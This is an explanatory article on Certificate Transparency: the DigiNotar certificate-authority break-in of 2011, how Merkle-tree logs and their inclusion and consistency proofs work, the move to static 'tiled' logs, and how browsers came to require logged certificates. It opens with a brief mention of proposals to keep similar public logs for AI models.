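# Certificate Transparency: public logs for detecting misuse by certificate authorities, and proposals to log AI models

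## Certificate authorities and the DigiNotar break-in of 2011

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that record web certificates, the files a browser uses to recognise the real owner of a website. Anyone can search the logs for certificates that should not exist, and nobody can change or remove an entry without leaving proof. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that signed certificates, and used its equipment to make false ones for Google, Facebook, the CIA and dozens of other names. Engineers at Google proposed CT after the break-in. Researchers have since proposed similar public records for AI models and their training runs.

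### Keys, certificates and trust stores

A website that uses HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, has a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically linked numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The operator can use the private key to put a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature, and nobody can forge one without the private key. In practice, the software signs a hash of the message, which is a short fingerprint computed from it. Finding two different messages with the same hash would take an unrealistic amount of computing.

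A browser connecting to google.com needs to know which public key belongs to that domain. Otherwise, someone who controls the network between a user and Google can substitute their own key, read the traffic and pass it on without either side noticing. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, and certificates are the web's defence against it. A certificate pairs a domain name with a public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signatures browsers accept. Before signing, the CA has to check that the applicant controls the domain (domain validation), for instance by sending a code to the site's administrator.

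Each browser or operating system comes with a trust store, a list of root certificates belonging to the CAs it accepts. The maker decides which CAs to include through its root program. A CA normally uses its root key to sign a few intermediate certificates and does its daily signing with the keys of those. The browser follows the chain of signatures up from the site's certificate and shows the padlock if the chain ends at a root in the store. If a certificate turns out to be bad, the CA can revoke it by putting its serial number on a published list, or by having its server return "revoked" when a browser queries that number through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

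Any trusted CA can vouch for any domain name. *Certificate Transparency*, an article by Laurie, one of the system's designers at Google, put the number of trusted CAs at several hundred. However carefully Google chooses its own CA, browsers will also accept a certificate for google.com from the most careless CA in their trust store. The weakest CA therefore limits the security of every site on the web, including sites whose owners have never heard of it. In 2011 a site's owner also had no reliable way to learn of a misissued certificate, meaning one that a CA signed without the domain owner's permission or in violation of the rules CAs must follow.

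DigiNotar was a small certificate authority. A group of notaries had founded it in 1998, and much of its work was for the Dutch government. In January 2011, Lamandé's *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V.* (2011) reported that the American security company VASCO had bought it for 10 million euros. Its website certificates brought in less than 100,000 euros in the first half of 2011, according to VASCO's *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011). But the DigiNotar root was in the trust stores of the major browsers, so its signature on a certificate for google.com was as good as any other authority's.

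### The break-in

Most of what is known about the intrusion comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm that DigiNotar called in on 30 August 2011 and that finished its work for the Dutch interior ministry. Its final report is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

DigiNotar had strong physical security for its signing machines, but its network security was weak. The machines stood in an inner room with a hand scanner and a PIN lock, behind a pair of interlocking doors. The private keys were kept in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures on request, and staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. Two people had to approve an ordinary certificate request.

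On 17 June the intruder got into two public web servers running an old version of DotNetNuke, a website management program, with known security holes. A configuration file on one of them contained a database password, which the intruder apparently used to run programs on a machine in the office network. From there, the intruder used home-made tools to pass remote desktop sessions through the firewall, disguised as ordinary encrypted web traffic, and was on the CA servers by 1 July. The interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins 2011), found that the intruder could get into all the CA servers because they belonged to a single Windows domain and accepted the same username and password, which was weak enough to guess by brute force. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software.

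The intruder could issue certificates without stealing a private key, because several keys stayed active around the clock so that the servers could sign revocation lists automatically. Anyone who controlled a server could also send certificates to the module for signing. The first attempts, on 2 July, failed. After a week of experiments, the intruder first succeeded at 13:05 on 10 July, with a certificate for *.google.com, which covers every address directly under google.com. By midnight there were 283 false certificates. Two batches of 124 each, on 18 and 20 July, brought the total to 531.

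The 531 fraudulent DigiNotar certificates carried 53 different names, among them Skype, Twitter, Facebook, Yahoo, the Tor anonymity network, Microsoft's update service and the Israeli, British and American foreign intelligence agencies. Of these certificates, 187 imitated the root certificates of rival certificate authorities, though none of the certificates that Fox-IT recovered could be used to sign others.

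DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, when a routine automatic test that had been out of order started working again and found certificates missing from the office records. Staff revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 more on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. An outside firm examined the systems, and by the end of the month DigiNotar believed it had contained the incident. VASCO later said an external audit had concluded that every fraudulent certificate had been revoked.

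Those three rounds come to 332, which leaves 199 of the 531. One of the 199 was a *.google.com certificate.

DigiNotar missed the *.google.com certificate because its CA software kept logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted database records. The surviving log entries gave the names on the certificates but not the serial numbers needed to revoke them. Fox-IT found the serial number of the *.google.com certificate only in a deleted file it recovered. It also found more than 200 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, two of them on the server that issued certificates for the Dutch government. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the true total was unverifiable. The absence of suspicious log entries did not rule out misuse, though their presence could suggest it.

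### Intercepted traffic in Iran

A false certificate for Google is useless unless someone can divert traffic meant for Google. Mikko (2011) pointed out in *DigiNotar Hacked by Black.Spook and Iranian Hackers*, on the blog of the security company F-Secure, that a government or an internet provider can do this for the users on its own network.

The scale of the attack is known because many browsers that encountered the certificate queried DigiNotar's OCSP server to check whether it had been revoked. The server relied on records that the intruder had already altered. It had no record of the certificate's serial number, and the standard reply for an unknown number was "good". The first queries arrived on 30 July, and query volume rose sharply on 4 August. By the evening of 29 August, when DigiNotar revoked the certificate, the server had replied "good" 654,313 times to 298,140 different internet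 addresses.

About 95% of these addresses were in Iran. A sample of the others were mostly proxies, VPN servers and Tor exit nodes. The figure of 300,000 is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since an office can share one address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never sent such queries. Fox-IT thought the attacker had most likely planted false entries in the servers that translate domain names into network addresses. The queries came in peaks followed by sudden drops, which is consistent with this explanation because such entries expire after a while.

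The attacker could have obtained victims' Gmail passwords, the contents of their mailboxes and their login cookies, small files that let whoever holds them into an account without the password. With control of a mailbox, the attacker could also reset the victim's passwords on Facebook or Twitter. Several traces pointed to a perpetrator in Iran. The intruder had also left a Persian phrase in a script on one of the CA servers, and the same phrase had appeared after a similar break-in in March 2011 at Comodo, a much larger CA. The public version of Fox-IT's findings does not name a suspect.

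The attack became public on 28 August, when a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted on a Google support forum about a warning Chrome displayed when he tried to open Gmail. The certificate had been issued 49 days earlier, and DigiNotar had known about the break-in for 40 days.

Chrome displayed the warning because of key pinning. *Public key pinning* (2011), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's personal blog, ImperialViolet, had described the feature that May. From version 13 on, Chrome contained a short list of public keys for Google's sites, belonging to Verisign, Equifax, GeoTrust and Google's own intermediate CA. Chrome refused a connection to google.com unless the certificate chain included one of those keys. DigiNotar's key was not on the list. A browser that checked only its trust store would have accepted DigiNotar's certificate.

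### The end of DigiNotar

On 29 August, Google announced in *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) that it would disable DigiNotar in Chrome while investigations continued. Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also acted. VASCO still expected the effect on its business to be minimal.

Within days Mozilla made the removal permanent. Its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had known about the break-in for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site; nobody knew how many false certificates existed; and attackers were using them on real people. Mozilla had kept Comodo in its trust store after Comodo's own break-in, and explained that Comodo, unlike DigiNotar, had detected the problem, contained it and reported it at once. The announcement also said, "The integrity of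 the SSL system cannot be maintained in secrecy." SSL is the older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.

When Mozilla stopped trusting DigiNotar, it at first spared the certificates that DigiNotar had issued under the Dutch government's own root, because the government's security team believed them safe. After an audit, the government changed its mind and Mozilla ended the exemption. Deleting the DigiNotar root was also not enough, since a browser might still accept its certificates if another CA had signed DigiNotar's key. Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) describes the second fix, which explicitly marked the root and several intermediates as distrusted.

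A court in Haarlem declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post. VASCO (2011) now expected to lose between 3.3 and 4.8 million dollars, before any legal claims. According to Laurie, the loss of the government certificates also kept the Dutch from buying and selling cars, clearing customs electronically and purchasing electricity on the international market. Expulsion is the strongest sanction a root program has, and it affects every honest customer of the CA as well as the CA.

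### Why pinning could not protect most sites

Pinning had caught what the CA system missed, but Chrome's way of pinning sites was impractical for the whole web. The list was built into Chrome, and Langley's post invited the owners of large, high-security sites to get in touch if they wanted to be on it. In September 2011 Chris Palmer of the Chrome team acknowledged to a standards working group, in *Certificate Pinning via HSTS*, that this procedure ("email us!") did not scale.

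The Chrome team proposed letting any site announce its own pins, which browsers would remember and enforce on later visits. Evans and others warned in a draft standard that a site would become unreachable if a key it had pinned later became invalid. Laurie thought no pin duration was satisfactory. A pin that lasts a few days gives little protection, but if it lasts for months, an operator who loses the key may be offline for months. A site cannot replace the pin in an emergency, because any mechanism that allowed this would also let an attacker replace it.

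Laurie also considered other proposals. Notary services scan the web and record the certificates they see, so that a browser can check whether a certificate has been seen before. But a site that has just renewed its certificate looks exactly like a site under attack, and the extra query slows down every page. Other proposals have domain owners list their valid CAs or certificates in the domain name system. In one version, the CA is supposed to check that list before it signs, but an intruder who controls the CA can skip the check. In the other, the browser checks the list, so it has to trust the companies that run domain names as it would otherwise trust CAs, and Laurie considered those companies' security record to be worse.

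### Detection in place of prevention

All of these schemes try to stop a browser from accepting a bad certificate. Laurie did not think prevention could be made reliable, because no one yet knows how to build a system that is safe from every attack. Fox-IT had similarly advised CAs to add detection to their preventive measures. But detection inside the company is limited because an intruder who takes over the signing can also edit the evidence, as had just happened at DigiNotar.

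The Google engineers wanted the evidence kept outside the certificate authorities. In notes for a talk in November 2012, published as ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2012), Langley starts by observing that it is odd for a company's address and directors to be generally on the public record when its public key, which everyone who visits its website relies on, is not. Langley knew which certificates for google.com were genuine, but had no way of knowing whether others existed.

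The simplest remedy, having every CA publish a list of what it signs, would help only against honest mistakes, according to ImperialViolet. DigiNotar could not have published the *.google.com certificate, because it did not know the certificate existed. The proposal would therefore have browsers reject any certificate that arrives without a signed promise of publication from an independent log. Someone who has taken over a CA must then either submit the false certificate to the log, where the domain's owner can see it, or keep it secret and have browsers refuse it.

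Laurie wrote that under that rule, misissuing a certificate without detection becomes impossible. *Certificate Transparency*, the specification from the internet standards body IETF, states more cautiously that logs do not prevent misissuance but ensure that interested parties "can detect" it. The cautious wording is better, because a log entry helps only if somebody reads it and acts. Google would surely have been reading the logs. If logs had been in place and browsers had insisted on them, Google could have learned of the false certificate within a day or two of 10 July, about three weeks before the mass interception began, and blocked it in Chrome. A small company with nobody watching for its name would have benefited much less.

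Some companies buy ordinary certificates for machines on their internal networks, and a public log exposes the names of those machines. Langley wanted an exception for such cases from the start.

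## How a Certificate Transparency log works

RFC 6962, a specification which the IETF published in June 2013, describes how a CA gets a log's signed promise to publish a certificate and how outsiders can later check that the log's operator kept that promise. The checks use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets outsiders confirm that one certificate is in a log of a billion by downloading less than a kilobyte.

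### From request to browser

Suppose the owner of example.com wants a certificate from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues six to ten million free certificates a day, according to its *How We Built a Data Warehouse Using ClickHouse* (2026). The CA's software first checks that the applicant controls the domain. It then assembles the certificate's contents, including the domain name, the site's public key, a serial number and an expiry date.

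The log's promise to add a certificate is called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). It is most convenient to put the SCT inside the certificate, because the website can then send it to browsers without new software. But a log can issue an SCT only for a certificate it has received, and inserting the SCT afterwards changes the certificate. Google's *Transparent Logging* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

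CAs get around this with a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus one extra field, the "poison extension". The CA marks this field as critical, and browsers must reject a certificate with a critical field they do not recognise, so nobody can use a precertificate to run a website. The CA's signature on the precertificate is still binding, and under RFC 6962, wrongly issuing a precertificate counts as wrongly issuing the certificate. The successor specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), adds that anyone who sees a precertificate can presume that the real certificate exists. A CA therefore cannot excuse a wrongly issued precertificate by claiming that it never issued the certificate.

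The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the chain of certificates linking it to a root certificate. Each log verifies the signatures and rejects any chain that does not end at a root on its own published list. Without this rule, anyone could flood the log with certificates they issued themselves. The log must also store the whole chain, so that every entry can be traced to a CA accountable for it.

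The log does not check whether the owner of example.com asked for the certificate. It may even accept certificates that have expired or that the CA has revoked. A log in 2011 would have accepted DigiNotar's false certificate for *.google.com, because DigiNotar's signature on it was genuine. Logs accept such certificates by design, so that domain owners like Google can find them.

Each log replies with an SCT, which contains the log's identifier, the time in milliseconds, and a signature over that time and the certificate's contents. The CA removes the poison extension, adds the SCTs, signs the result and sends it to the site's owner.

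When a browser later connects to example.com, it removes the SCTs from its copy of the certificate to recover the contents that the logs signed. It then verifies each signature with the log's public key, which comes from a list that the browser maker distributes. Chrome currently requires SCTs from two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, and the logs must belong to at least two operators. If Chrome's list of logs hasn't been updated for 70 days, it stops enforcing the rule, since it might otherwise reject good certificates with SCTs from logs newer than its list.

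A website can also send SCTs itself while the connection is being set up. RFC 6962 allowed a third route, in which the website passes on a signed OCSP response containing the SCTs. *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026) put this route's share at well under one in ten million connections and announced that in May 2026 Chrome would stop counting SCTs sent this way.

### The maximum merge delay

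The browser never contacts the log during this process. It has a signature from the log's operator but no evidence that the certificate is in the log.

When a log signs an SCT, it may well not have added the certificate yet. RFC 6962 requires the log to return the SCT immediately but gives it a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, to add the entry. This period is usually 24 hours, according to the Let's Encrypt post *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). The delay lets the log add entries in batches without making the CA wait to finish the certificate.

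This is why the specification describes an SCT as a promise. An attacker with a false certificate and genuine SCTs has up to a day before the log must publish the entry. That is much shorter than the 49 days between the issue of DigiNotar's false certificate for Google and its discovery. A more serious problem arises if the log's operator signs an SCT but never adds the entry, whether because of a breakdown or on purpose.

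Submitting test certificates and checking whether they appear in the log will reveal a malfunction. However, as Hardenize's *Chrome removes One Google Log requirement from CT policy* points out, this will not catch a dishonest operator, who can hide a single certificate and publish everything else, including the tests. The better check starts from the SCT on a certificate in actual use. Once the merge delay has passed, anyone who holds that SCT can demand proof that the entry is in the log. If the log cannot supply the proof, the SCT is evidence against the operator, since only the log's private key could have signed it.

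### An eight-entry tree

To see what such a proof consists of, take a log with eight entries, a to h. Each entry holds a certificate's contents and the timestamp from its SCT, so anyone with the finished certificate can reconstruct the entry exactly. The log arranges the entries in a tree:

```
                      root
              /                  \
          ABCD                    EFGH
         /    \                  /    \
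       AB      CD              EF      GH
      /  \    /  \            /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D          E    F  G    H
     |    |  |    |          |    |  |    |
     a    b  c    d          e    f  g    h
```

The capital letters are hashes. A is the hash of entry a, AB is a hash computed from A and B, and so on up to the root. RFC 6962 uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 32-byte output, and gives one formula for the leaves at the bottom and another for the nodes above them:

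```
leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
node hash = SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)
```

The sign || means joining two strings of bytes end to end. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1, and they prevent a forgery. Without them, AB would be both the hash of the 64 bytes of A followed by B and the leaf hash of an "entry" consisting of those 64 bytes. A log operator could then pass off a layer of hashes as a layer of entries, and two different lists would have the same root. With the prefixes, a leaf's input always starts with the byte 0 and a node's with the byte 1, so the two inputs can never be the same.

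If any entry changes, its leaf hash changes, and so does every hash on the way up to the root. The root therefore commits the operator to all eight entries and to their order. The log signs the root, the number of entries, and the time together to produce a signed tree head.

**Proving that an entry is there.** Suppose someone has certificate f and the signed tree head, and asks the log for an inclusion proof. The log sends three hashes: E, GH and ABCD. The person checking computes the rest:

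```
F    = SHA-256(0x00 || f)
EF   = SHA-256(0x01 || E || F)
EFGH = SHA-256(0x01 || EF || GH)
root = SHA-256(0x01 || ABCD || EFGH)
```

If the last line equals the root in the signed tree head, f is in the log. The entry's position determines the order of the two hashes in each line. Counting from zero, f is number 5, which is 101 in binary. Reading from the right, a 1 puts the supplied hash on the left and a 0 puts it on the right, so E goes on the left, GH on the right and ABCD on the left. This rule works for a tree whose size is a power of two; other sizes need a small correction at the right-hand edge. To fake the proof for a missing certificate, the operator would need to find two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible in practice.

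**Proving that nothing has changed.** Suppose a monitor saved the tree head when the log had only six entries, a to f. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the log splits the list at the largest power of two below that number. Six entries split into four and two, so the old root was the hash of ABCD and EF.

The log has since grown to eight entries, and the monitor asks for a consistency proof. The log sends EF, GH and ABCD, and the monitor uses them to compute both roots:

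```
old root = SHA-256(0x01 || ABCD || EF)
new root = SHA-256(0x01 || ABCD || SHA-256(0x01 || EF || GH))
```

If the first result matches the saved tree head and the second matches the new one, the first six entries are identical in both versions. If the operator had replaced entry c in the meantime, the hash C would be different, and so would CD and ABCD. Neither the old nor the new value of ABCD would produce both roots, so no set of hashes would satisfy both lines.

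Some consistency proofs are shorter. When a log grows from four entries to eight, it needs to send only EFGH, because the monitor already has ABCD as its saved root.

### The length of the proofs

The inclusion proof for f needed one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and a tree gains a level only when the number of entries doubles. For n entries, an inclusion proof contains at most log2(n) hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof contains at most one more. An inclusion proof therefore has at most 3 hashes for eight entries, 20 for a million, and 30 for a billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes.

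*Certificate Transparency Search*, a search service's page at ctlogs.dev, counted 127.4 billion entries in 2026 across all the public logs on Google's and Apple's lists, for 30.1 billion certificates. Entries outnumber certificates because CAs submit each certificate to several logs. If all those entries were in a single tree, an inclusion proof would need 37 hashes, or 1,184 bytes.

### Who checks what

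The specifications divide the work among five parties.

| Party | Task | Failure it is there to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Checks who controls the domain, submits the precertificate, signs the certificate | Applicants who do not control the domain |
| Log operator | Admits only chains that end at a known root, keeps the whole chain, publishes every entry | Junk submissions, and CAs that would disown a certificate |
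| Monitor | Reads every new entry and looks for names it cares about | Misissued certificates |
| Auditor | Requests inclusion and consistency proofs | Logs that break a promise or alter old entries |
| Browser | Rejects certificates that lack enough valid SCTs | Certificates that nobody logged |

Monitoring takes more work than auditing. A monitor downloads all the entries behind a signed tree head, recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. It repeats this with the new entries when the next tree head appears. SSLMate, which sells monitoring, keeps the contents of every log in a 51-terabyte database, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. An auditor needs only a few tree heads and some short proofs. One program can do both jobs.

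Many programs that read the logs don't verify the signature on the tree head or check that the entries belong under its root. In *The names tiles Static CT API extension*, Valsorda (2025), an engineer who designed the newer type of log, described reviewing two new log readers in one week that did neither and only collected domain names. Valsorda guessed that a large part of all log reading, perhaps most of it, works this way. Heavy traffic at a log is therefore poor evidence that anyone is checking it.

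Browsers are the obvious auditors because they see the SCTs in use, but a browser that requests an inclusion proof for a certificate reveals to the log's operator which site its user is visiting. To protect privacy, RFC 6962 suggests asking a trusted third party instead, or requesting proofs for a batch of certificates from around the same time. Hardenize dates Chrome's own auditing of SCTs to March 2021. Google also tests the logs from outside with a program called Monologue, which checks that they are reachable, that certificates appear in them and that their tree heads are consistent. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome's security engineers take turns handling Monologue's alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours.

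### What an entry proves

When Chrome accepts a certificate, at least two organisations have signed a promise to publish it. If one keeps that promise, anyone can find the certificate within the merge delay. Once others have saved a tree head that covers the entry, the log's operator cannot remove or change it without failing a consistency check.

A log entry does not show that the certificate is legitimate. In the log, a false certificate for google.com looks like a real one, with the same kind of chain and an equally valid proof, and only Google can tell them apart with certainty. Even after a false certificate is found, RFC 6962 allows for the possibility that the CA refuses to revoke it.

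The guarantee also covers only certificates that someone submitted. If software does not check for SCTs, an attacker can use an unlogged certificate against it and leave no log entry.

The proofs are also limited because each relates an entry to only one tree head. An operator who kept two trees and showed each to a different audience could give both audiences valid proofs. In 2013 the designers expected people to catch this by comparing tree heads, and RFC 6962 states that such misbehaviour will be "promptly and publicly detectable". The method of comparison was to come in a separate document. By 2021 there was still no standard method, and Laurie and colleagues wrote that it is necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party, which is a considerable retreat for a system meant to reduce the trust people had to place in CAs.

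### Version 2.0

The 2021 specification, RFC 9162, formally replaced RFC 6962. It keeps the tree and both hash formulas, and adds step-by-step procedures for verifying each kind of proof. A log may use any hash function listed in a registry, whereas RFC 6962 required SHA-256.

Laurie and colleagues also changed the precertificate. In the older design, it is technically a certificate with the same serial number as the final one, although the general certificate standard forbids a CA to reuse a serial number. Version 2.0 puts the contents in a different kind of signed file that no browser could mistake for a certificate, so the poison extension is unnecessary. It also lets a website send an inclusion proof along with the SCT, so that a browser could check that the certificate is in the log instead of relying on the log's promise to add it.

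In practice, RFC 9162 did not replace its predecessor. When Chrome rewrote its rules in 2025, the new rules covered logs of the 2013 type and logs of a newer design. Engineers had developed that design separately, largely because the old logs had become so expensive to run.

### Why the old logs were expensive

Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Aas put the annual cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's RFC 6962 logs at nearly $1 million, most of it the cost of keeping the entries in a relational database. Let's Encrypt had split its log into shards, separate logs that each covered a year, and later shortened the period to six months. Each shard still took up between 7 and 10 terabytes. One test log failed when it hit a 16-terabyte limit in the database software.

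Serving read requests was a large part of the expense of running a log. In the 2013 design, the server looks up or computes an answer to every request, and each certificate has a different proof, so caching the answers helps little. Monitors repeatedly overloaded the logs by trying to download everything. Operators responded by limiting how fast anyone could read, which slowed down the people looking for misissued certificates.

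The merge delay caused trouble too. Several important logs missed their own deadline, and a browser may stop trusting a log that does.

Few organisations were willing to run a log. Valsorda called the list of operators "uncomfortably short". The shortage is a weakness because the system relies on SCTs from independent organisations.

### Static logs

Valsorda proposed the alternative in 2023 and built the first version, a program named Sunlight, with Let's Encrypt. CAs submit certificates to it as they do to an older log, and browsers check the same SCTs, but people read the log differently.

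A static log publishes its tree as ordinary files, called tiles. Each full tile holds 256 hashes from one level of the tree, or 256 certificates at the bottom. The log grows only at its right-hand end, so a full tile never changes. Any cheap file server can deliver it, and caches can keep copies. The signed tree head, which this design calls a checkpoint, is also a small file.

Readers have to assemble their own proofs. A full tile holds 256 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 8 kilobytes, and spans eight levels of the tree. In a tree with a billion entries, four tiles are enough to get from an entry to the top, plus a few for the tree's unfinished right-hand edge. A reader downloads tens of kilobytes where the old server would have sent 960 bytes, but the operator no longer computes anything for each request.

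Sunlight also removes most of the merge delay. It gathers incoming certificates into a pool, and at short intervals it closes the pool, adds its contents to the tree and starts a new one (Valsorda, 2026, *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*). The CA waits briefly for its SCT because Sunlight returns it only after adding the entry to the log. The SCT includes the entry's number, which an auditor can use to find the right tiles directly.

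The browser still receives only a signature from the operator, so the number does not make the SCT a proof. Other software could also assign the number first and publish the tiles later. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) therefore set a maximum merge delay of one minute for static logs, although a strict reading of the design would suggest zero. The change from 24 hours to one minute still greatly reduces the time an attacker can count on.

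The savings appear large. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* describes Tuscolo as the first static log, and Valsorda says it costs about $10,000 a year.

In *Static Certificate Transparency*, MerkleMap, a certificate search service that refused to support the new format, disputes the cost comparison. It calculates that 20 terabytes of database storage cost $27,600 a year at Amazon's list price. It says the total should not exceed $100,000 to $200,000 even with large servers and several copies, or $20,000 on dedicated hardware. MerkleMap also objects that users cannot look up a proof in a static log from a certificate's hash alone, as they could in the older logs.

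The second complaint is correct, because the log has no database behind it. The entry number in the SCT makes up for this only when the reader has the SCT. The estimate for dedicated hardware is not far above Tuscolo's bill, so some of the saving may come from cheaper machines rather than from tiles. Even so, overloaded logs and throttled monitors remain a problem, and this matters more for catching misissued certificates than the size of Let's Encrypt's bill.

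### How far the change had gone by late 2026

Chrome began to accept SCTs from static logs in March 2025, and Apple's Safari also opened its log programme to them. Both browsers at first also required at least one SCT from an older log, according to Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025). Nobody had yet tried the new software under full load, and several logs might have failed at once. Monitors also needed time to add support for the new format, because a monitor that could not read tiles would have missed any certificate recorded only in static logs.

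By November 2025, Chrome had approved static logs from three operators, and many of the major monitors could read them. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the extra requirement and said CAs could rely on the change in every copy of Chrome no earlier than mid-March 2026. Chrome's policy no longer includes the requirement.

Let's Encrypt moved to static logs fastest. It stopped adding entries to its old log, Oak, in December 2025, when many CAs were already getting SCTs from its two static logs, Sycamore and Willow (McPherrin 2025, *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*). It scheduled Oak's last shards for shutdown after the end of February 2026. IPng Networks became the first small independent organisation to run a static log, apart from one affiliated with Valsorda. Operators can now choose among several programs, including Sunlight, Azul, Itko, CompactLog and Google's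 TesseraCT (Transparency.dev, *Introducing TesseraCT*).

The older logs are still in use. DeBlasio said Chrome would keep accepting new RFC 6962 logs through at least 2026 and had no date for ending support. Some operators combine the two designs. Yang (2026) reported in *Optimizing RFC 6962 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency* that the Chinese CA TrustAsia added tiles to its existing RFC 6962 logs in May 2026 so that monitors could download them faster.

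A more thorough redesign, called Merkle Tree Certificates, would combine the certificate and the log entry in one system, and Google plans to have it in production by about the end of 2027 (Ristić, 2026, *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*). Under the IETF's draft standard, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), each CA keeps a log of everything it issues, and services called cosigners sign statements of what that log contains.

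## How browsers made public logging a condition of trust

The 2013 standard, RFC 6962, did not require anyone to log certificates. Logging made extra work for CAs and exposed their mistakes to the public. An intruder like the one at DigiNotar would have skipped it. Most CAs started logging only when browsers began to penalise certificates without SCTs.

### Extended validation certificates

Chrome's first penalty applied to extended validation (EV) certificates, which a CA issues after extra checks on the applicant's identity. At the time, Chrome displayed the owner's legal name beside the web address of a site with an EV certificate. In September 2013 the Chrome team announced that from early 2015 it would stop showing the name if the certificate lacked enough SCTs, though the site would still load.

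*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, a 2019 study of Chrome's rollout by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, found that most CAs waited until the last month before the deadline to start putting SCTs in their EV certificates. A few never adopted the practice. Verizon's Cybertrust put SCTs in only 6 of the 8,556 EV certificates it issued between January 2015 and July 2018.

Chrome exempted EV certificates already in use if they were in the logs on 1 January 2015, and it shipped a list of them. At first this list preserved the company name on more than 70% of EV connections.

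### All new certificates

The next penalty was a full-page warning in place of the site, which Chrome applied in 2016 to new certificates from Symantec, a large CA that had misissued some certificates. That October, Sleevi (2016), in *Announcement*, gave a year's notice that Chrome would require SCTs for every new certificate from a publicly trusted CA.

The Chrome team asked for objections and in February 2017 held a two-day meeting with 55 people from CAs, browser makers, log operators and other organisations. The team then moved the date to April 2018. Other browser makers were working on their own support for CT, and companies needed time to set up controls for their internal certificates.

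Chrome began enforcing the rule in version 68, in late July 2018, for certificates issued after 30 April. Older certificates kept working, which avoided breaking many sites at once, but a CA could escape the rule by backdating a certificate.

Apple followed by requiring public logging for certificates issued from 15 October 2018, and at first used Chrome's list of accepted logs, according to DigiCert (2018). Apple's rule covers apps as well as the Safari browser.

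Firefox did not require SCTs on desktop until February 2025. Its early code for checking them slowed connections, and some of its developers doubted that the benefit justified the work. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, announced that version 135 would refuse connections without enough SCTs. Firefox for Android began doing the same in November 2025. Asked about a former Mozilla colleague's criticism of CT, Keeler did not fundamentally disagree that the design was complicated for the "relatively weak security properties" it delivered in practice. But a browser could ignore most of the complexity and just check the SCTs as extra signatures, and Keeler thought CT was still useful when used this way.

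### What the rollout broke

Six of the 2019 study's eight authors worked at Google, which gave the team unusually good data and a stake in the result. The team used Chrome's usage statistics, detailed error reports from users who had agreed to send them, a January 2018 crawl of three lists of websites, the contents of 36 logs, and 75 threads from Chrome's help forum.

In the week ending 1 February 2018, before the general rule took effect, 63.2% of HTTPS connections already met Chrome's policy. Few site owners had done anything to bring this about. Of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular, 42.4% had certificates that Cloudflare, a company that delivers other people's websites, had obtained and logged for them. Another 26.8% had certificates from Symantec, which Chrome already required to log its certificates. Compliance was lower among smaller sites, at 36% of the HTTPS sites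 in a list of 1.9 million, compared with 54% in the top 10,000.

By the week ending 2 September 2018, the rule covered 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those passed. Stark and colleagues call this minimal breakage. It is a good result for a change of this size, though roughly one in 500 of all HTTPS connections still failed the check. The number of sites in error reports rose from 119 in a week at the start of July to 9,649 that week. The ten sites that caused the most errors had no SCTs, and eight belonged to governments.

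Users clicked through 49% of CT warnings, compared with 28.2% of all certificate warnings that Chrome allowed them to bypass. The study does not explain the difference. Many of the forum threads came from a 2016 bug that made outdated copies of Chrome reject properly logged sites. Users in the threads switched off antivirus software or changed browser. "I had to download another browser, which im starting to like," one wrote. If only one browser enforces a rule, it can therefore lose users. The rule also protects people less, because someone under a real attack may open the same site in a browser that doesn't check.

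The authors think breakage stayed low mainly because site owners didn't have to do anything. Once a CA puts SCTs in its certificates, all its customers comply. By contrast, the pinning scheme in which each site announced its own pins depended on owners to configure it correctly. Few tried, and Chrome dropped it.

Enforcing the rule in stages also helped, because mistakes at one CA were discovered before the rule applied to all CAs. Because browser makers wrote their own policies, they could respond to a faulty log by rejecting its new SCTs while still accepting the old ones.

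Even so, Stark and colleagues are unsure whether CT would have spread without Google and Cloudflare behind it. The EV figures support that doubt, since most CAs waited for the deadline even though the standard was published and logs were running.

### The rules on SCTs today

Chrome requires two SCTs, or three for certificates valid for more than 180 days. At least one must come from a log that Chrome still accepts when it checks the certificate. The others may come from logs it has since retired, if those logs signed them before being retired, so losing one log does not make Chrome reject every site that used it.

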